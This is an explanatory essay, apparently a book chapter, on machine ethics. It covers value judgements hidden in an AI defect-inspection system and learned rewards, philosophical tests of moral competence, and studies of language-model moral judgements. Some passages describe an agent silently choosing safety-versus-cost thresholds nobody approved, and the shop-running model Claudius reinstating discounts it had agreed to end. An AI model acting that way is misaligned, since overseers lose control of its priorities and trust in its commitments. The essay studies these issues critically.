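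The estimate of p can also contain a value choice. The system learned to recognise defects from photographs labelled by people who, like Douglas's pathologists, had to decide how to classify doubtful cases. Suppose the labellers were cautious and called so many harmless scratches defects that the system gives every part twice the correct probability of being defective. A threshold of 0.2% then rejects parts whose true probability is only 0.1%, just as if the managers had set L at €40,000. The labellers have, in effect, unknowingly doubled the value placed on a defective brake. The German Ethics Council points out that reducing some statistical errors can increase others, and that deciding which errors matter most is often an ethical question as well as a technical one.

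The costs can also go out of date. If a customer starts fitting the same part to a heavier and faster vehicle, a defect becomes more dangerous, but L stays at €20,000 until somebody changes it. As with the Iron Dome, the same program then has different effects. People who fix the values in advance therefore also have a duty to keep asking whether they are still right, and Moor warned that economic incentives could discourage such questions. A firm that saves €35,820 a day by counting only warranty claims has such an incentive.

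People may not know what they value until they see what they would have to give up for it. Moor (1985) made this point himself a few years later. He observed that computers make new actions possible, that new values emerge from these, and that old values then need reconsidering. He thought that comparing policies forces us to discover our preferences and make them explicit. A board of directors might sincerely declare that safety comes first, then realise from the last row of the table that it will not scrap every part to prevent one more defect. Moor could reply that the basic goals of life and happiness have stayed the same. But a strict division between ends and means would require the priority between safety and cost to be settled before anyone considered the means, and here it was not.

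The division is easier to defend as a rule about authority, under which people set the values, the machine applies them, and people can revise them when they see the results. The rule does not determine which people should set the values. The firm's managers save the money while the drivers run the risk, so the managers may have had no right to choose the value of L alone, even though the rule allows it.

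### Goals that conflict or stay vague

The inspection system balanced only two losses, both in euros. Suppose the car maker needs 9,500 parts a day and its contract imposes a penalty for each missing part. At the threshold of 0.2%, the firm ships only 9,000. For a part with a 0.5% chance of a defect, shipping has an expected cost of €100 (0.005 × €20,000). Scrapping it has an expected cost of €39.80 (0.995 × €40) plus the penalty. So if the penalty is above €60.20, a program that minimises total cost will ship 500 of the doubtful parts.

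The managers have not changed the value they set on safety. But whoever negotiated the contract changed the safety of the brakes, perhaps without knowing that the penalty would enter the same calculation. In a large system, dozens of departments may contribute such figures. Each can be reasonable in its own context while the program combines them into priorities that nobody approved. This supports Johnson's claim better than the brake example alone, because no single number in the program is the value judgement.

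If the managers gave safety absolute priority, the program would scrap everything, because the estimated probability is never quite zero. A more practical solution is a constraint, like the temperature limit in the control loop, that forbids the system to ship any part above 0.2%. The firm then misses its delivery target and pays the penalty, however large. Or the program could calculate the results of several policies, as in the table, and leave the choice to a manager. Parts arrive every nine seconds, too fast for anyone to decide on each one, but a manager can choose a policy once a month.

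All these solutions need somebody to make their goals precise. In a commentary on *Fully Autonomous AI*, the computer scientist Louise Dennis discusses the gap between an abstract goal and the fixed, measurable quantity that often serves as a goal in AI systems. The gap arises when designing a complex system is reduced to defining a utility function, a formula that scores each outcome. "Ship only safe parts" is an abstract goal. A programmer has to turn it into a threshold and decide whether a scratch that will cause a squeal but never an accident makes a part unsafe.

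Sometimes people leave a goal vague on purpose. Two managers who would never agree on L may both sign a document that promises safe parts. Laws contain similar wording. Johnson and Verdicchio observe that terms such as "unacceptable" and "dangerous" in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act are open to debate and vary between cultures. Vague wording lets people postpone a disagreement until a case forces them to settle it. A program needs a specific threshold, so whoever writes the threshold settles the disagreement for them.

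With a language-model agent, it may be that no person sets the threshold. A plant manager can type "scrap anything risky, but don't waste good parts", and the agent will start work. It has to decide which parts are too risky to keep, just as an agent told to run a reactor "as hot as is safe" has to choose a safety margin. The machine is then setting a priority between human safety and money, which violates Moor's prohibition, and this can happen without anyone intending it or noticing. A new human inspector would also have to interpret the instruction, but he would probably ask what "risky" means. The firm can likewise require the agent to propose a threshold and wait for a manager to approve it.

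### Objectives learned from people

Engineers can also avoid writing down an objective by having the system learn one. People compare pairs of possible decisions and say which they prefer, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain their answers. A common model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for the two decisions. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and the larger the difference, the more reliably people should prefer the better decision. The algorithm adjusts the rewards until the predicted preferences match the observed ones as closely as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the system on those rewards.

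This method has the advantage that the values come from people and nobody needs to put a price on an injury, but people disagree. Suppose ten inspectors judge a part with a 0.5% chance of being defective. Six think as if L were €2,000 and would ship it, while four think as if L were €20,000 and would scrap it. To match a 60% preference for shipping, the algorithm gives shipping a reward about 0.41 higher than scrapping. A system that maximises reward will then ship *every* such part, so the four cautious inspectors' judgements have no effect on the decision.

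The engineers could have averaged the inspectors' values instead. The average of L is (6 × 2,000 + 4 × 20,000) / 10 = €9,200, which gives a threshold of about 0.43%, so the system would scrap the part. Both methods use the same ten inspectors' opinions, so the decision depends on how the engineers combine them. That is a choice about whose view of safety should count and how much, though an engineer may well regard it as a software detail.

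The system also learns from what people do under their particular working conditions. If inspectors pass doubtful parts on Friday afternoons to meet a quota, the algorithm cannot detect from their decisions alone that they are tired and under pressure, so it will infer that they care less about defects. Asking them in a quiet room might produce better answers, though they may be stricter when no delivery depends on what they say.

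Even perfectly observed human behaviour may be the wrong model for a machine. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, point out that much research on aligning AI with human values uses how people would act as its benchmark. But studies have found that people sometimes judge humans and AI systems differently in the same situation. Drivers might forgive an inspector who lets one bad part in a thousand through, for example, but expect a machine to do better. Engineers would then have to choose between the standard that inspectors follow and the standard that drivers would apply to the machine, and they could not resolve this by collecting feedback from the inspectors.

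Learning also makes it harder to tell when an objective has changed. If the system updates its reward function every week, the implied value of L might drift from €20,000 to €12,000 over a year without anyone having decided to lower it. Moor held that computers should not decide to change our basic values and priorities. It is debatable whether this drift counts as such a decision, but the effect on drivers is the same either way. The firm can prevent the drift by freezing the reward function after training and requiring approval for each update.

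To approve a proposal, managers must be able to find out what is in it. The learned reward may be spread across millions of numbers in a neural network, none of which is L. But engineers can test the system's behavior by presenting it with parts whose probability of a defect rises in small steps and noting where it switches from shipping to scrapping. If it switches at 1%, it is acting as if shipping a defective part were 99 times as bad as scrapping a good one, which puts L at €3,960. The managers can then decide whether they would defend that figure to an injured driver. The test covers only the cases the engineers try, so a firm that wants the same system to inspect steering columns has to repeat the test for them.

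## Whether machines can judge moral questions competently

Managers who discover that their inspection system assigns a value of €3,960 to avoiding a defective brake may ask a language model whether that figure is defensible. Its answer will probably mention the injured driver, discuss what a life is worth and recommend a higher figure. Whether they should follow that advice depends partly on how competent the model is at moral questions. Moor would examine its record and its reasons. But nobody has a list of correct answers to compare the record with, and philosophers disagree about what makes a moral answer correct.

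### Three views of moral competence

Moral realists think that the claim "it would be wrong to dismiss a packer because she was ill in March" states a fact, which could hold even if everyone at the firm believed otherwise. On this view, a machine is competent if its verdicts reliably match the moral facts, whether or not it feels anything about them. The best evidence would be a record of correct verdicts, but to compile one we would already have to know the facts. A realist can still test a machine on clear cases, just as one can check a new thermometer in melting ice and boiling water without owning another. Hardly anyone doubts that it is wrong to torture a person for fun, so a machine that got this wrong would fail. Passing such tests is weaker evidence, because a machine could be right about every easy case and unreliable on hard ones. Agreement with the majority also has limited value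 for a realist, since a model trained on the writings of a slave-owning society would match that society's verdicts best by defending slavery.

Expressivists think moral claims express attitudes instead of reporting facts. A. J. Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), an early and blunt version of this view, argues that calling an act wrong adds no information about it and only shows disapproval. A competent machine would therefore need fairly coherent attitudes of its own that affect what it does. Without them, it could predict which firings people will condemn, as a pollster can, but could not condemn any itself. The best evidence of such attitudes would be the machine's conduct, especially when acting on them has drawbacks. If a model calls a firing wrong and then drafts the notice as soon as the manager asks, an expressivist will doubt that it ever disapproved. How hard it is to test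 for attitudes depends on what they are. If disapproval is a felt emotion, nobody knows how to check a machine for it, but if it is a settled tendency to avoid certain acts and protest against them, engineers could look for it in the machine's logs.

Contractualists think an act is wrong if it breaks principles that people could agree on or, in T. M. Scanlon's version, principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A competent machine would find such principles and justify them to each person affected, including whoever does worst under them. Its reasons and its replies to objections would be evidence of its competence. Opinion polls are less useful. If 80 out of 100 packers accept a rule that dismisses anyone who is ill for over a month, the other 20 may have chronic illnesses and so a reasonable objection.

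People's opinions also depend on how one describes the case. Chen and Xie asked 1,002 US adults about a runaway mine train that will kill four miners unless someone diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. Of those who read about a repairman at the switch, 71.1% thought he was permitted to divert the train, and the figure was the same for a repair robot. When the description added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, the figure fell to 61.8%, although the robot's action was the same. An engineer who wants a machine to follow whatever people agree on must therefore choose which description to show them.

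Some disagreements about machines arise because people set different standards for competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that current language models lack moral competence if the term is reserved for agents capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others. It is less clear that they lack the ability to identify the morally relevant considerations in a case, evaluate them and reach a judgement that fits the context. People have used three well-known arguments to deny that machines have one or both kinds of competence.

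### Alien grounds

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some might even be "correct". He objected that computers would make them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He thought a computer's intelligence, however acquired, must be alien to authentic human concerns.

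Moor's comparison with a foreign doctor answers part of this, since an outsider can be well informed. A computer never has a bacterial infection, but may be very good at deciding how to treat one. Moor also complained that Weizenbaum had not made clear what he meant by "bases". Weizenbaum might have meant the computer's internal operation, but whether this resembles a person's depends on how it is described. Samuel's checkers program, for example, looks ahead like a human player but does not evaluate positions like one. Weizenbaum might instead have meant the justifications a computer could give. These would not necessarily be unacceptable, since a computer might conceivably support a judgement with detailed precedents or even a superb theory of justice. Moor admitted that this might never happen, but he did not think it impossible.

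Language models seem to support Moor's view. Their developers train them on a vast amount of human writing, and the models justify their verdicts with ordinary human reasons. But the same training makes the evidence he relied on less trustworthy. MYCIN's explanations came from the rules that produced its advice, whereas a language model's stated reasons may have little to do with how it reached its verdict. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the facsimile problem, a term from Haas and colleagues (2026). A model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

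One can therefore restate Weizenbaum's objection as the claim that people do not know whether a model's verdict depends on the reasons it gives, even if those reasons are acceptable. Researchers can test this by varying details that should make no moral difference and seeing whether the verdict changes. But Weizenbaum also thought people ought not to give computers such tasks even if they sometimes decided correctly. This is an objection to computers' right to decide, so no record of good decisions could refute it.

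### Reckoning and judgement

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is calculation with representations by a system that has no commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. Judgement is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and appropriate to the situation. His argument can be set out as follows:

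1. To judge, a system must distinguish the world from its own representations of it and defer to the world when they differ.
2. It can do this only if the difference matters to it.
3. Nothing matters to present AI systems.
4. Therefore they reckon but do not judge.

If the camera in the brake factory jams and keeps sending the same photograph, an inspector who cares about drivers will wonder why every part has the same scratch and stop the line. Unless an engineer has foreseen this fault, the system will keep calculating probabilities from that photograph, even though it no longer shows the parts going past.

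Smith wrote before the current language models existed. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a friend of his, maintains in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* that his conclusion still holds. She argues that chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but have no self for which anything is at stake. She presents this as her own view, and it is hard to see what experiment would settle it.

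Critics have objected that Smith idealises judgement. People often fall short of his standard, as he admitted, so besides knowing that they can judge, one needs to know how often they do and what happens when they don't. Suppose an independent panel finds that 30 out of 100 dismissals by managers were unreasonable, mostly because the manager was tired or held a grudge, and that a program which merely reckons got 20 out of 100 wrong. Unless the program's mistakes were worse, the workers would have been better off with it.

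The standard also depends on a particular view of ethics. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall. Finding that act means solving a maximisation problem, and reckoning may be just what that requires. Smith also did not provide a way to tell which tasks require judgement. Without one, people may apply the word "judgement" to whatever machines cannot yet do. In the eighteenth century, people saw exceptional mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, and they came to regard arithmetic as mindless only after machines could do it.

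Smith's defenders can reply that caring has practical effects, since someone who cares about the outcome looks for missing facts and checks the ones they have. This makes part of his theory testable. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) assesses moral competence by whether a system identifies the morally relevant features of a case, weighs them, connects them with moral reasons, reaches a coherent judgement and recognises when it needs more information. The paper criticises most tests for giving the model a scenario in which the relevant features already stand out. If a machine that cares about nothing still asked the right questions when those features were harder to spot, caring would be less necessary for good decisions than Smith believed.

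### Practical wisdom

A third argument goes back to Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, the ability to recognise what a particular situation calls for. A foreman, for example, intends to speak to a packer about her lateness. She normally jokes with everyone, but this morning she is silent, so he leaves it for another day. He could not turn this into a rule, because silent people are sometimes only tired, and some would rather hear bad news at once. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, connect this idea with the philosopher John McDowell, for whom a virtuous person sees what to do in a way that resists systematic formulation. They argue that people can appreciate and respond to situations in ways that machines cannot, because nobody can codify these capacities. If anyone could, they add, engineers would probably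 have coded them into machines already.

This is a good argument against a program whose engineers wrote all its rules. It is weaker against learned models, which can acquire skills that nobody has put into words, as the distillation column's controller did.

Moor made a more general reply in 1979 to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that all intelligent behaviour involves capacities that nobody can program. Dreyfus pointed out that people grasp a situation as a whole and pick out what is essential. Moor illustrated this with the sentence "Christopher Columbus had global recognition which no computer has ever had", whose double meaning a reader gets at once, without conscious analysis. He agreed that the computers of his day could not do this, but thought that what seems to follow no laws at one level might follow them at another. Language models can now explain such puns, though no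 one has written down rules for doing so. "Uncodifiable" may mean that people cannot state a skill as rules, or that no computation could reproduce it. The foreman's example supports only the first claim, but the argument depends on the second, which is stronger.

But a model can learn the wrong thing. Gerst's program recognised lorries by the rain clouds above them, and a model could likewise treat a sad tone as a sign that someone has been wronged. There is some evidence of this. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, that irrelevant additions to a case changed the number of morally relevant features eight models listed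 but hardly changed what those features were about. These results are compatible, because a model can notice the same considerations each time and still weigh them differently.

The German Ethics Council analyses practical reason into eight components. In a program that advises on dismissals, one could look for each of them:

| Component of practical reason | What one could check in the program |
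|---|---|
| Understanding moral terms | Whether it distinguishes an unfair dismissal from an unpopular one |
| Making distinctions and feeling empathy | Whether it notices that two workers with equal output are in very different situations |
| Weighing conflicting values | How it balances twenty years' service against the firm's losses |
| Reflecting on rules | Whether it questions a rule that counts sick days as absences |
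| Grasping complex situations intuitively | Whether it finds what matters in an unsorted personnel file |
| Discernment | Whether it recognises that a case only looks like an earlier one |
| Justifying judgements and actions | Whether its reasons answer the worker's objections |
| Controlling affects and impulses | Whether it acts on its judgement when a manager presses it not to |

The council would not accept eight good results as proof of practical reason. It allows that AI systems may share some of these abilities, but argues that in people they influence one another and belong to an indivisible whole of body and soul, shaped by a culture. The council is right about the mutual influence. The foreman's empathy affects how he reads the rule on lateness, and a test of rules alone would not detect this. That is a reason to test machines on whole cases, but to conclude that only a living body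 could have all these abilities, the council would need to explain which of them depends on a body. Empathy is the best candidate if it means sharing another person's feelings, but a program may be able to recognise that someone is suffering without sharing the feeling.

### Blind comparisons with people

The philosopher Colin Allen and two colleagues proposed a "moral Turing test" in 2000. As *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes it, a machine qualifies as morally competent only if its moral judgements are indistinguishable from human ones.

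Aharoni and colleagues (2024) ran a modified moral Turing test with GPT-4, then a leading model. They showed 299 US adults pairs of explanations of why an act was right or wrong, one by a person and one by the model, without revealing the sources. The participants rated the model's explanations higher on nearly every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy they seemed. After learning that a computer had written one of each pair, they identified it more often than chance would predict. GPT-4 therefore failed to pass as human, perhaps because people preferred its answers. This is a good reason to stop using indistinguishability as a measure of competence, since a machine that reasoned better than most people would fail too.

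Dillion and colleagues (2025) chose a stronger competitor, the philosopher who writes *The Ethicist*, an advice column in the *New York Times*. Americans rated the advice of a later model, GPT-4o, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. Zhu and Lazar carefully describe this as rivalling an expert in *perceived* moral expertise. The raters saw only the text and may have rewarded a considerate tone or a thorough answer. A realist would want to know whether they can recognise correct advice. A contractualist might give their approval more weight, but would first ask the people the advice affects, such as the sister in a letter about a disputed inheritance.

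Other researchers directly compare models' verdicts with people's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* mentions a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of moral scenarios and people's. A correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, and it can be high even when the ratings themselves differ. Suppose people rate the wrongness of three acts as 2, 4 and 6 out of 10, and a model rates them 4, 6 and 8. The correlation is 1.0. But if a firm disciplines workers for any act rated above 5, it would punish one act using people's ratings and two using the model's.

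### Who should get a kidney

Choosing between two patients avoids this problem, because only the order matters. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models from 2024 and 2025 14 such choices that people had made in an earlier study. In each choice, two patients need the only available kidney and may differ in age, how much they drank before their diagnosis, and how many family members depend on them. Each model made all 14 choices 60 times.

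When the patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models mostly agreed with the majority of people, who favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. The models matched people less well on dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependants, the opposite of what most people chose. Another experiment used eight patient profiles that combined age, drinking and general health. The models agreed with 289 human participants on the top two and bottom two profiles, but many models put drinking ahead of age, whereas people put age first. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while some people preferred an older patient if the younger one both drank heavily and had cancer.

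People also disagreed with one another more than each model disagreed with itself. Across the 14 choices, 17.31% of human answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.24% and 6.19% of the models' answers. The researchers regard this as a failure to represent reasonable disagreement, but it does not by itself show incompetence. If 83 of 100 people favour one patient and all 100 hold firm views, any one of them asked 60 times will give the same answer each time, much as a model does. But 100 hospitals with their own committees will preserve some of the disagreement, which would be lost if they all consulted the same model. A contractualist has reason to worry about this loss, because some of the minority may have objections that nobody can reasonably dismiss. A realist would worry only if the model's choice were wrong.

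The models' lack of hesitation is more troubling. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across most of the scenarios, but the models very rarely did. Rewording the option as "I need more information" made little difference for most models. Smith's defenders would expect this behaviour from a system to which nothing matters. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, found much more hesitation when they interviewed 20 Americans about similar choices. Six were unsure of some of their judgements, and four changed their minds during the conversation. Ten used thresholds or similar rules, such as ignoring a difference until it became large enough to matter.

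Training can bring a model's verdicts closer to people's. Dickerson and colleagues used 30 decisions from each of 132 people to adjust several smaller models, then tested them on each person's next ten. The most successful, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% correct predictions to 77%. A decision tree, which is a sequence of simple questions about the patients' attributes, scored 78% on the same task. Since a decision tree can score this well without understanding kidneys or families, such scores are hardly evidence that a model understands them. The adjusted models also learned to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases that the person had decided, and they missed over three-quarters of the cases in which the person had flipped one.

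Newer models may do better, but more capable models do not necessarily agree more with people. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models relied on different moral concerns than a representative sample of Americans did, and that the gap grew as models became more capable. A moral realist could interpret the growing gap as progress or as error, and the survey cannot show which is correct.

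### Reporting a friend

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime committed by anyone from a stranger to a member of the witness's family. The researchers varied the seriousness of the crime and asked each model three questions. Is it right to report the crime? Do people report it? Do you report it? With four levels of seriousness, four degrees of closeness and 27 wordings for each combination, the three questions produced 1,296 prompts, and each model answered every prompt three times.

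The models judged it right to report the crime in over 90% of cases on average, but predicted that people would do so in only about half. The predicted rate fell as the relationship with the offender became closer. In one example, a man's best friend breaks into a house and steals the valuables. The model o3-mini answered that reporting the friend was right, because friendship should not outweigh the duty to act. When asked what people do, it answered that they often stay silent out of loyalty. When the models were asked what they themselves would do, they chose to report in over 90% of cases, in line with what they had called right.

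This need not be an inconsistency, as the researchers call it, because a woman may believe that people ought to report a violent brother and also know that most would not. A model that called silence right because it was common would be more worrying. The researchers are more convincing when they warn that a model which gives loyalty so little weight may be culturally selective, since in some traditions duties to relatives are part of what makes an act right. Someone who asks such a model about a brother's minor fraud might get advice that their community would find heartless.

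It is also uncertain how well the models predict behaviour. As a check, four people assessed 80 of the scenarios, and their answers correlated strongly with the predictions. But they judged whether someone should report the crime, while the models predicted whether people do report it. To test the predictions, the researchers would have needed evidence of what witnesses had done.

### Reasons and lists of reasons

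Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that tests which mainly check whether models match human judgements may be inadequate, because a model can agree with most people for poor reasons or disagree for good ones. The MoReBench benchmark assesses the reasoning itself. Philosophers wrote a scoring rubric for each of 1,000 dilemmas, listing the considerations that a good analysis should include, and another model checked which of them appeared in each answer. Even the best models missed a surprising number of these considerations.

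Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison unfair, because the philosophers had been writing checklists and the models essays. They gave the models the philosophers' task for 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of each human rubric the model's own rubric covered:

| Model | Covered in its essay | Covered in its rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
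| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |

In a further comparison, the models also found 5,748 considerations that the philosophers had missed, while the philosophers found 2,542 that the models had missed. Some low scores were due to flaws in the rubrics. About 44% of the human-written rubrics did not meet the benchmark's requirement that they be general, and correcting this raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

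This is good evidence that language models know what people consider morally relevant, but weaker evidence that they can judge. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, covered slightly more in its rubric than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but far less in its essay. Listing considerations is probably the easier part of moral reasoning, so the rubric result does not show that the small model reasons as well as the large one. A rubric on the packer's dismissal can mention both her illness and the firm's losses without indicating which should carry more weight. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that organising considerations into a sound answer is a separate ability, and they look to further training to improve it.

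### Consistency under rewording

Anyone who weighs considerations should be able to rank them. If a model rates a lie as worse than a broken promise, and a broken promise as worse than an insult, it should also rate the lie as worse than the insult. This property is called transitivity. If the model instead rates the insult as worse than the lie, its judgments form a cycle, and no assignment of weights to the three wrongs could produce them.

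Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They asked each model which of two short stories described the worse wrong, comparing seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, in all 21 possible pairs. They repeated the comparisons with six sets of stories of different severity, each in two orders of presentation, which gave 12 sets of answers per model and 60 altogether. Language models choose words by probability, so the researchers read the probability of each answer directly.

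The researchers applied several standards. Under the most lenient, the more probable answer in every pair only had to fit a single ranking, and 36 of the 60 sets passed. A strict version also required the model to give that answer at least 90% of the time, and eight passed. Another standard allowed the model to mix several rankings, as a person might who sees a question differently on different days, and only 13 sets passed. Suppose a model calls a lie worse than a broken promise 90% of the time, and the broken promise worse than an insult 80% of the time. At most 10% of its rankings can disagree with the first answer and at most 20% with the second, so at least 70% must rank the lie as worse than the insult. If the model calls the lie worse than the insult only 40% of the time, no mixture of rankings can explain its answers.

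The lenient result shows that the models' answers have a good deal of structure. If the more probable answer in each of the 21 pairs had been a matter of chance, only about one set in 416 would have fitted a ranking. But that structure may not be moral. Swapping the order of the two stories changed the ranking or the model's violations of transitivity in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst wrong before the swap and second from the bottom after it. A model that just favoured whichever story came first could produce a neat ranking from a fixed list of pairs, and that ranking would reverse when the stories were swapped. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest of the five, but its results still changed in three of six comparisons.

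Averaging hides such problems. Suppose a model gives these answers to two sets of stories:

| How often the model calls | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| the lie worse than the broken promise | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| the broken promise worse than the insult | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| the lie worse than the insult | 40% | 90% | 65% |

Each set of answers is circular, but averaging them gives a sensible ranking with the lie as the worst. Wasson and colleagues found the same effect in their data. After averaging, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much as most people rank them. For three of these models, the ranking did not match any single set of answers. Earlier studies that averaged over many questions and found human-like values may therefore have reported values that the models did not show in any single set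 of answers.

There are two reasons not to draw too strong a conclusion. People's moral choices are also sensitive to wording and order, although studies that allow for some variation have found human moral judgement to be transitive. The researchers also ran the models without the step-by-step reasoning they can do before answering, so the result is most relevant to software that asks a model for a quick verdict, for instance to sort complaints overnight. A firm could reduce the problem by putting each question in both orders and passing the case to a person whenever the answers differ.

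### Conduct and understanding

All these tests collect verbal answers, even when they ask a model "Do you report it?" A firm that lets a model act needs to know whether the model's conduct follows from its stated judgements, and there are reasons for doubt. Wasson and colleagues cite research in which models' accounts of their own values did not predict their later judgements, and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found gaps between the principles models endorsed and their verdicts on particular cases. Both findings compare a model's answers with its other answers, not with its actions. Claudius, the model that ran Anthropic's office shop, did act against what it had said when it agreed to end its discounts and then offered them again within days. The stakes were small, and a forgetful human shopkeeper might do the same, but an expressivist would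 give this kind of evidence more weight than any questionnaire.

Researchers could test whether an agent acts on its moral judgements by giving it a goal that conflicts with a judgement it has already stated. Suppose a model has agreed that firms should not dismiss people for being ill. A week later, it is told to cut the wage bill by 5%, and the quickest way is to list the workers with the most sick days for dismissal. Researchers could see whether it lists them, objects or looks for another way to save the money. They would have to repeat the test with different jobs and wordings, and conceal from the model that it was being tested.

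Understanding is harder to observe than conduct, but researchers can look inside a model. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites work showing that a fairly simple calculation on a model's internal activity can identify which moral concerns a text involves. The model therefore holds information about whether a story is about harm or loyalty, which partly answers the suspicion that it only arranges words. But it may not use this information when it decides. Researchers could test this by artificially weakening the signal for harm and checking whether the verdicts change only in cases of harm. Smith would not accept even a clear result as evidence of judgement, because it would leave open whether harm matters to the model. The result would still help with the restated version of Weizenbaum's objection, because people would know something about the grounds on which the model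 decides.

Haas and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that evidence of moral competence is needed before anyone relies on a model at scale. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works, gives the allocation of organ transplants as an example. A hospital can check a model's answers to a few hundred past cases, but the next patient may differ from all of them in a way that matters. If the model got the past cases right by responding to the right considerations, the hospital has some reason to expect it to handle the new case too, but it has no such reason if the model gave those answers because they resembled ones in its training data.

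## Who answers for a machine's decision

However carefully a hospital tests its model, the model will sometimes allocate a kidney to the wrong patient, and the family will want to know who is answerable. A famous slide, reportedly from an internal IBM training course in 1979, offers advice that would avoid the problem altogether. It reads "a computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must never make a management decision. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traces the image to a 2017 tweet. The person who posted it later said that a flood had destroyed the original, and IBM's archivists searched for the presentation without success. The slide is therefore weak evidence of what IBM taught its managers, but one can assess the argument without knowing who wrote it.

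The conclusion follows only with two premises that the slide leaves out:

1. Nobody can hold a computer accountable.
2. Somebody must be accountable for every management decision. (hidden)
3. If a computer makes a decision, nobody else is accountable for it. (hidden)
4. Therefore a computer must never make a management decision.

Few people would dispute that somebody should be accountable for a dismissal. It is less clear that nobody is accountable when a computer makes the decision, because the managers who installed the program can still answer for it. The slide's stated premise, that a computer can never be held accountable, is also open to doubt. Courts fine companies and make them pay damages, even though a company has no body or mind of its own. A legislature could in principle give a program a bank account and make it liable in the same way. But people would have to put the money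 in, and a fine would deter them rather than the program.

### Causing harm, deserving blame and paying

Suppose the learning controller in a chemical plant overheats a reactor. The fault ruins a batch worth €60,000, and escaping steam burns an operator's arm. Asking who is responsible can mean asking what caused the accident (causal responsibility), who deserves blame or must justify their conduct (moral responsibility), or whom the law will punish or require to pay (legal responsibility). These do not always fall on the same person or thing. A sticking valve may cause a burn but cannot deserve blame for it. An insurer may have to pay although it did nothing wrong. An engineer who disconnects an alarm deserves blame even if, by luck, nobody gets hurt.

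The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* relies on a similar classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, which adds the duties of a person's role and the capacity to understand norms and act on them. The controller clearly has causal responsibility, whether or not one says it acts, but it lacks this capacity. People are nevertheless tempted to blame computers, which are often the nearest cause of the harm and seem to have intentions. They may then see no need to look for human mistakes. The encyclopedia also cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's advice to keep accountability separate from liability to compensate. If the plant's insurer pays the operator promptly, for example, he may never learn why the reactor overheated.

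### The responsibility gap

The best-known defence of the claim that nobody else is accountable comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. His argument runs:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to prevent it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control everything it does.
3. Nobody else qualifies, including the machine.
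4. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

Matthias thinks the operating manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying how the machine will behave. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

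Learning weakens this arrangement in stages. A conventional programmer writes every instruction and can find and correct her errors. The rules of an expert system such as MYCIN can also be inspected. A neural network stores what it has learned as a mass of numerical weights, so its makers have to infer its behaviour from tests. With reinforcement learning in the field, even those tests go out of date because the system keeps changing, and it has to make errors to improve. Matthias imagines a self-adjusting lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the optimum, but could not have predicted this delay.

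Some learning machines do not fit this description, because engineers can test a policy before they use it, as the partners did with the distillation column, and freeze it afterwards.

Foresight also comes in degrees. Say a firm runs 50 learning controllers, each with a 1% chance of overheating its reactor in any year. Nobody can predict which one will fail or when, but the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, and the firm should expect about five in ten years. If it omits an independent shut-off device, it cannot claim it had no idea a reactor might overheat. Matthias dismissed statistical knowledge because it cannot rule out a particular error. That is true, but people regularly hold one another responsible for taking risks whose exact outcome they could not foresee, as when a driver speeds past a school.

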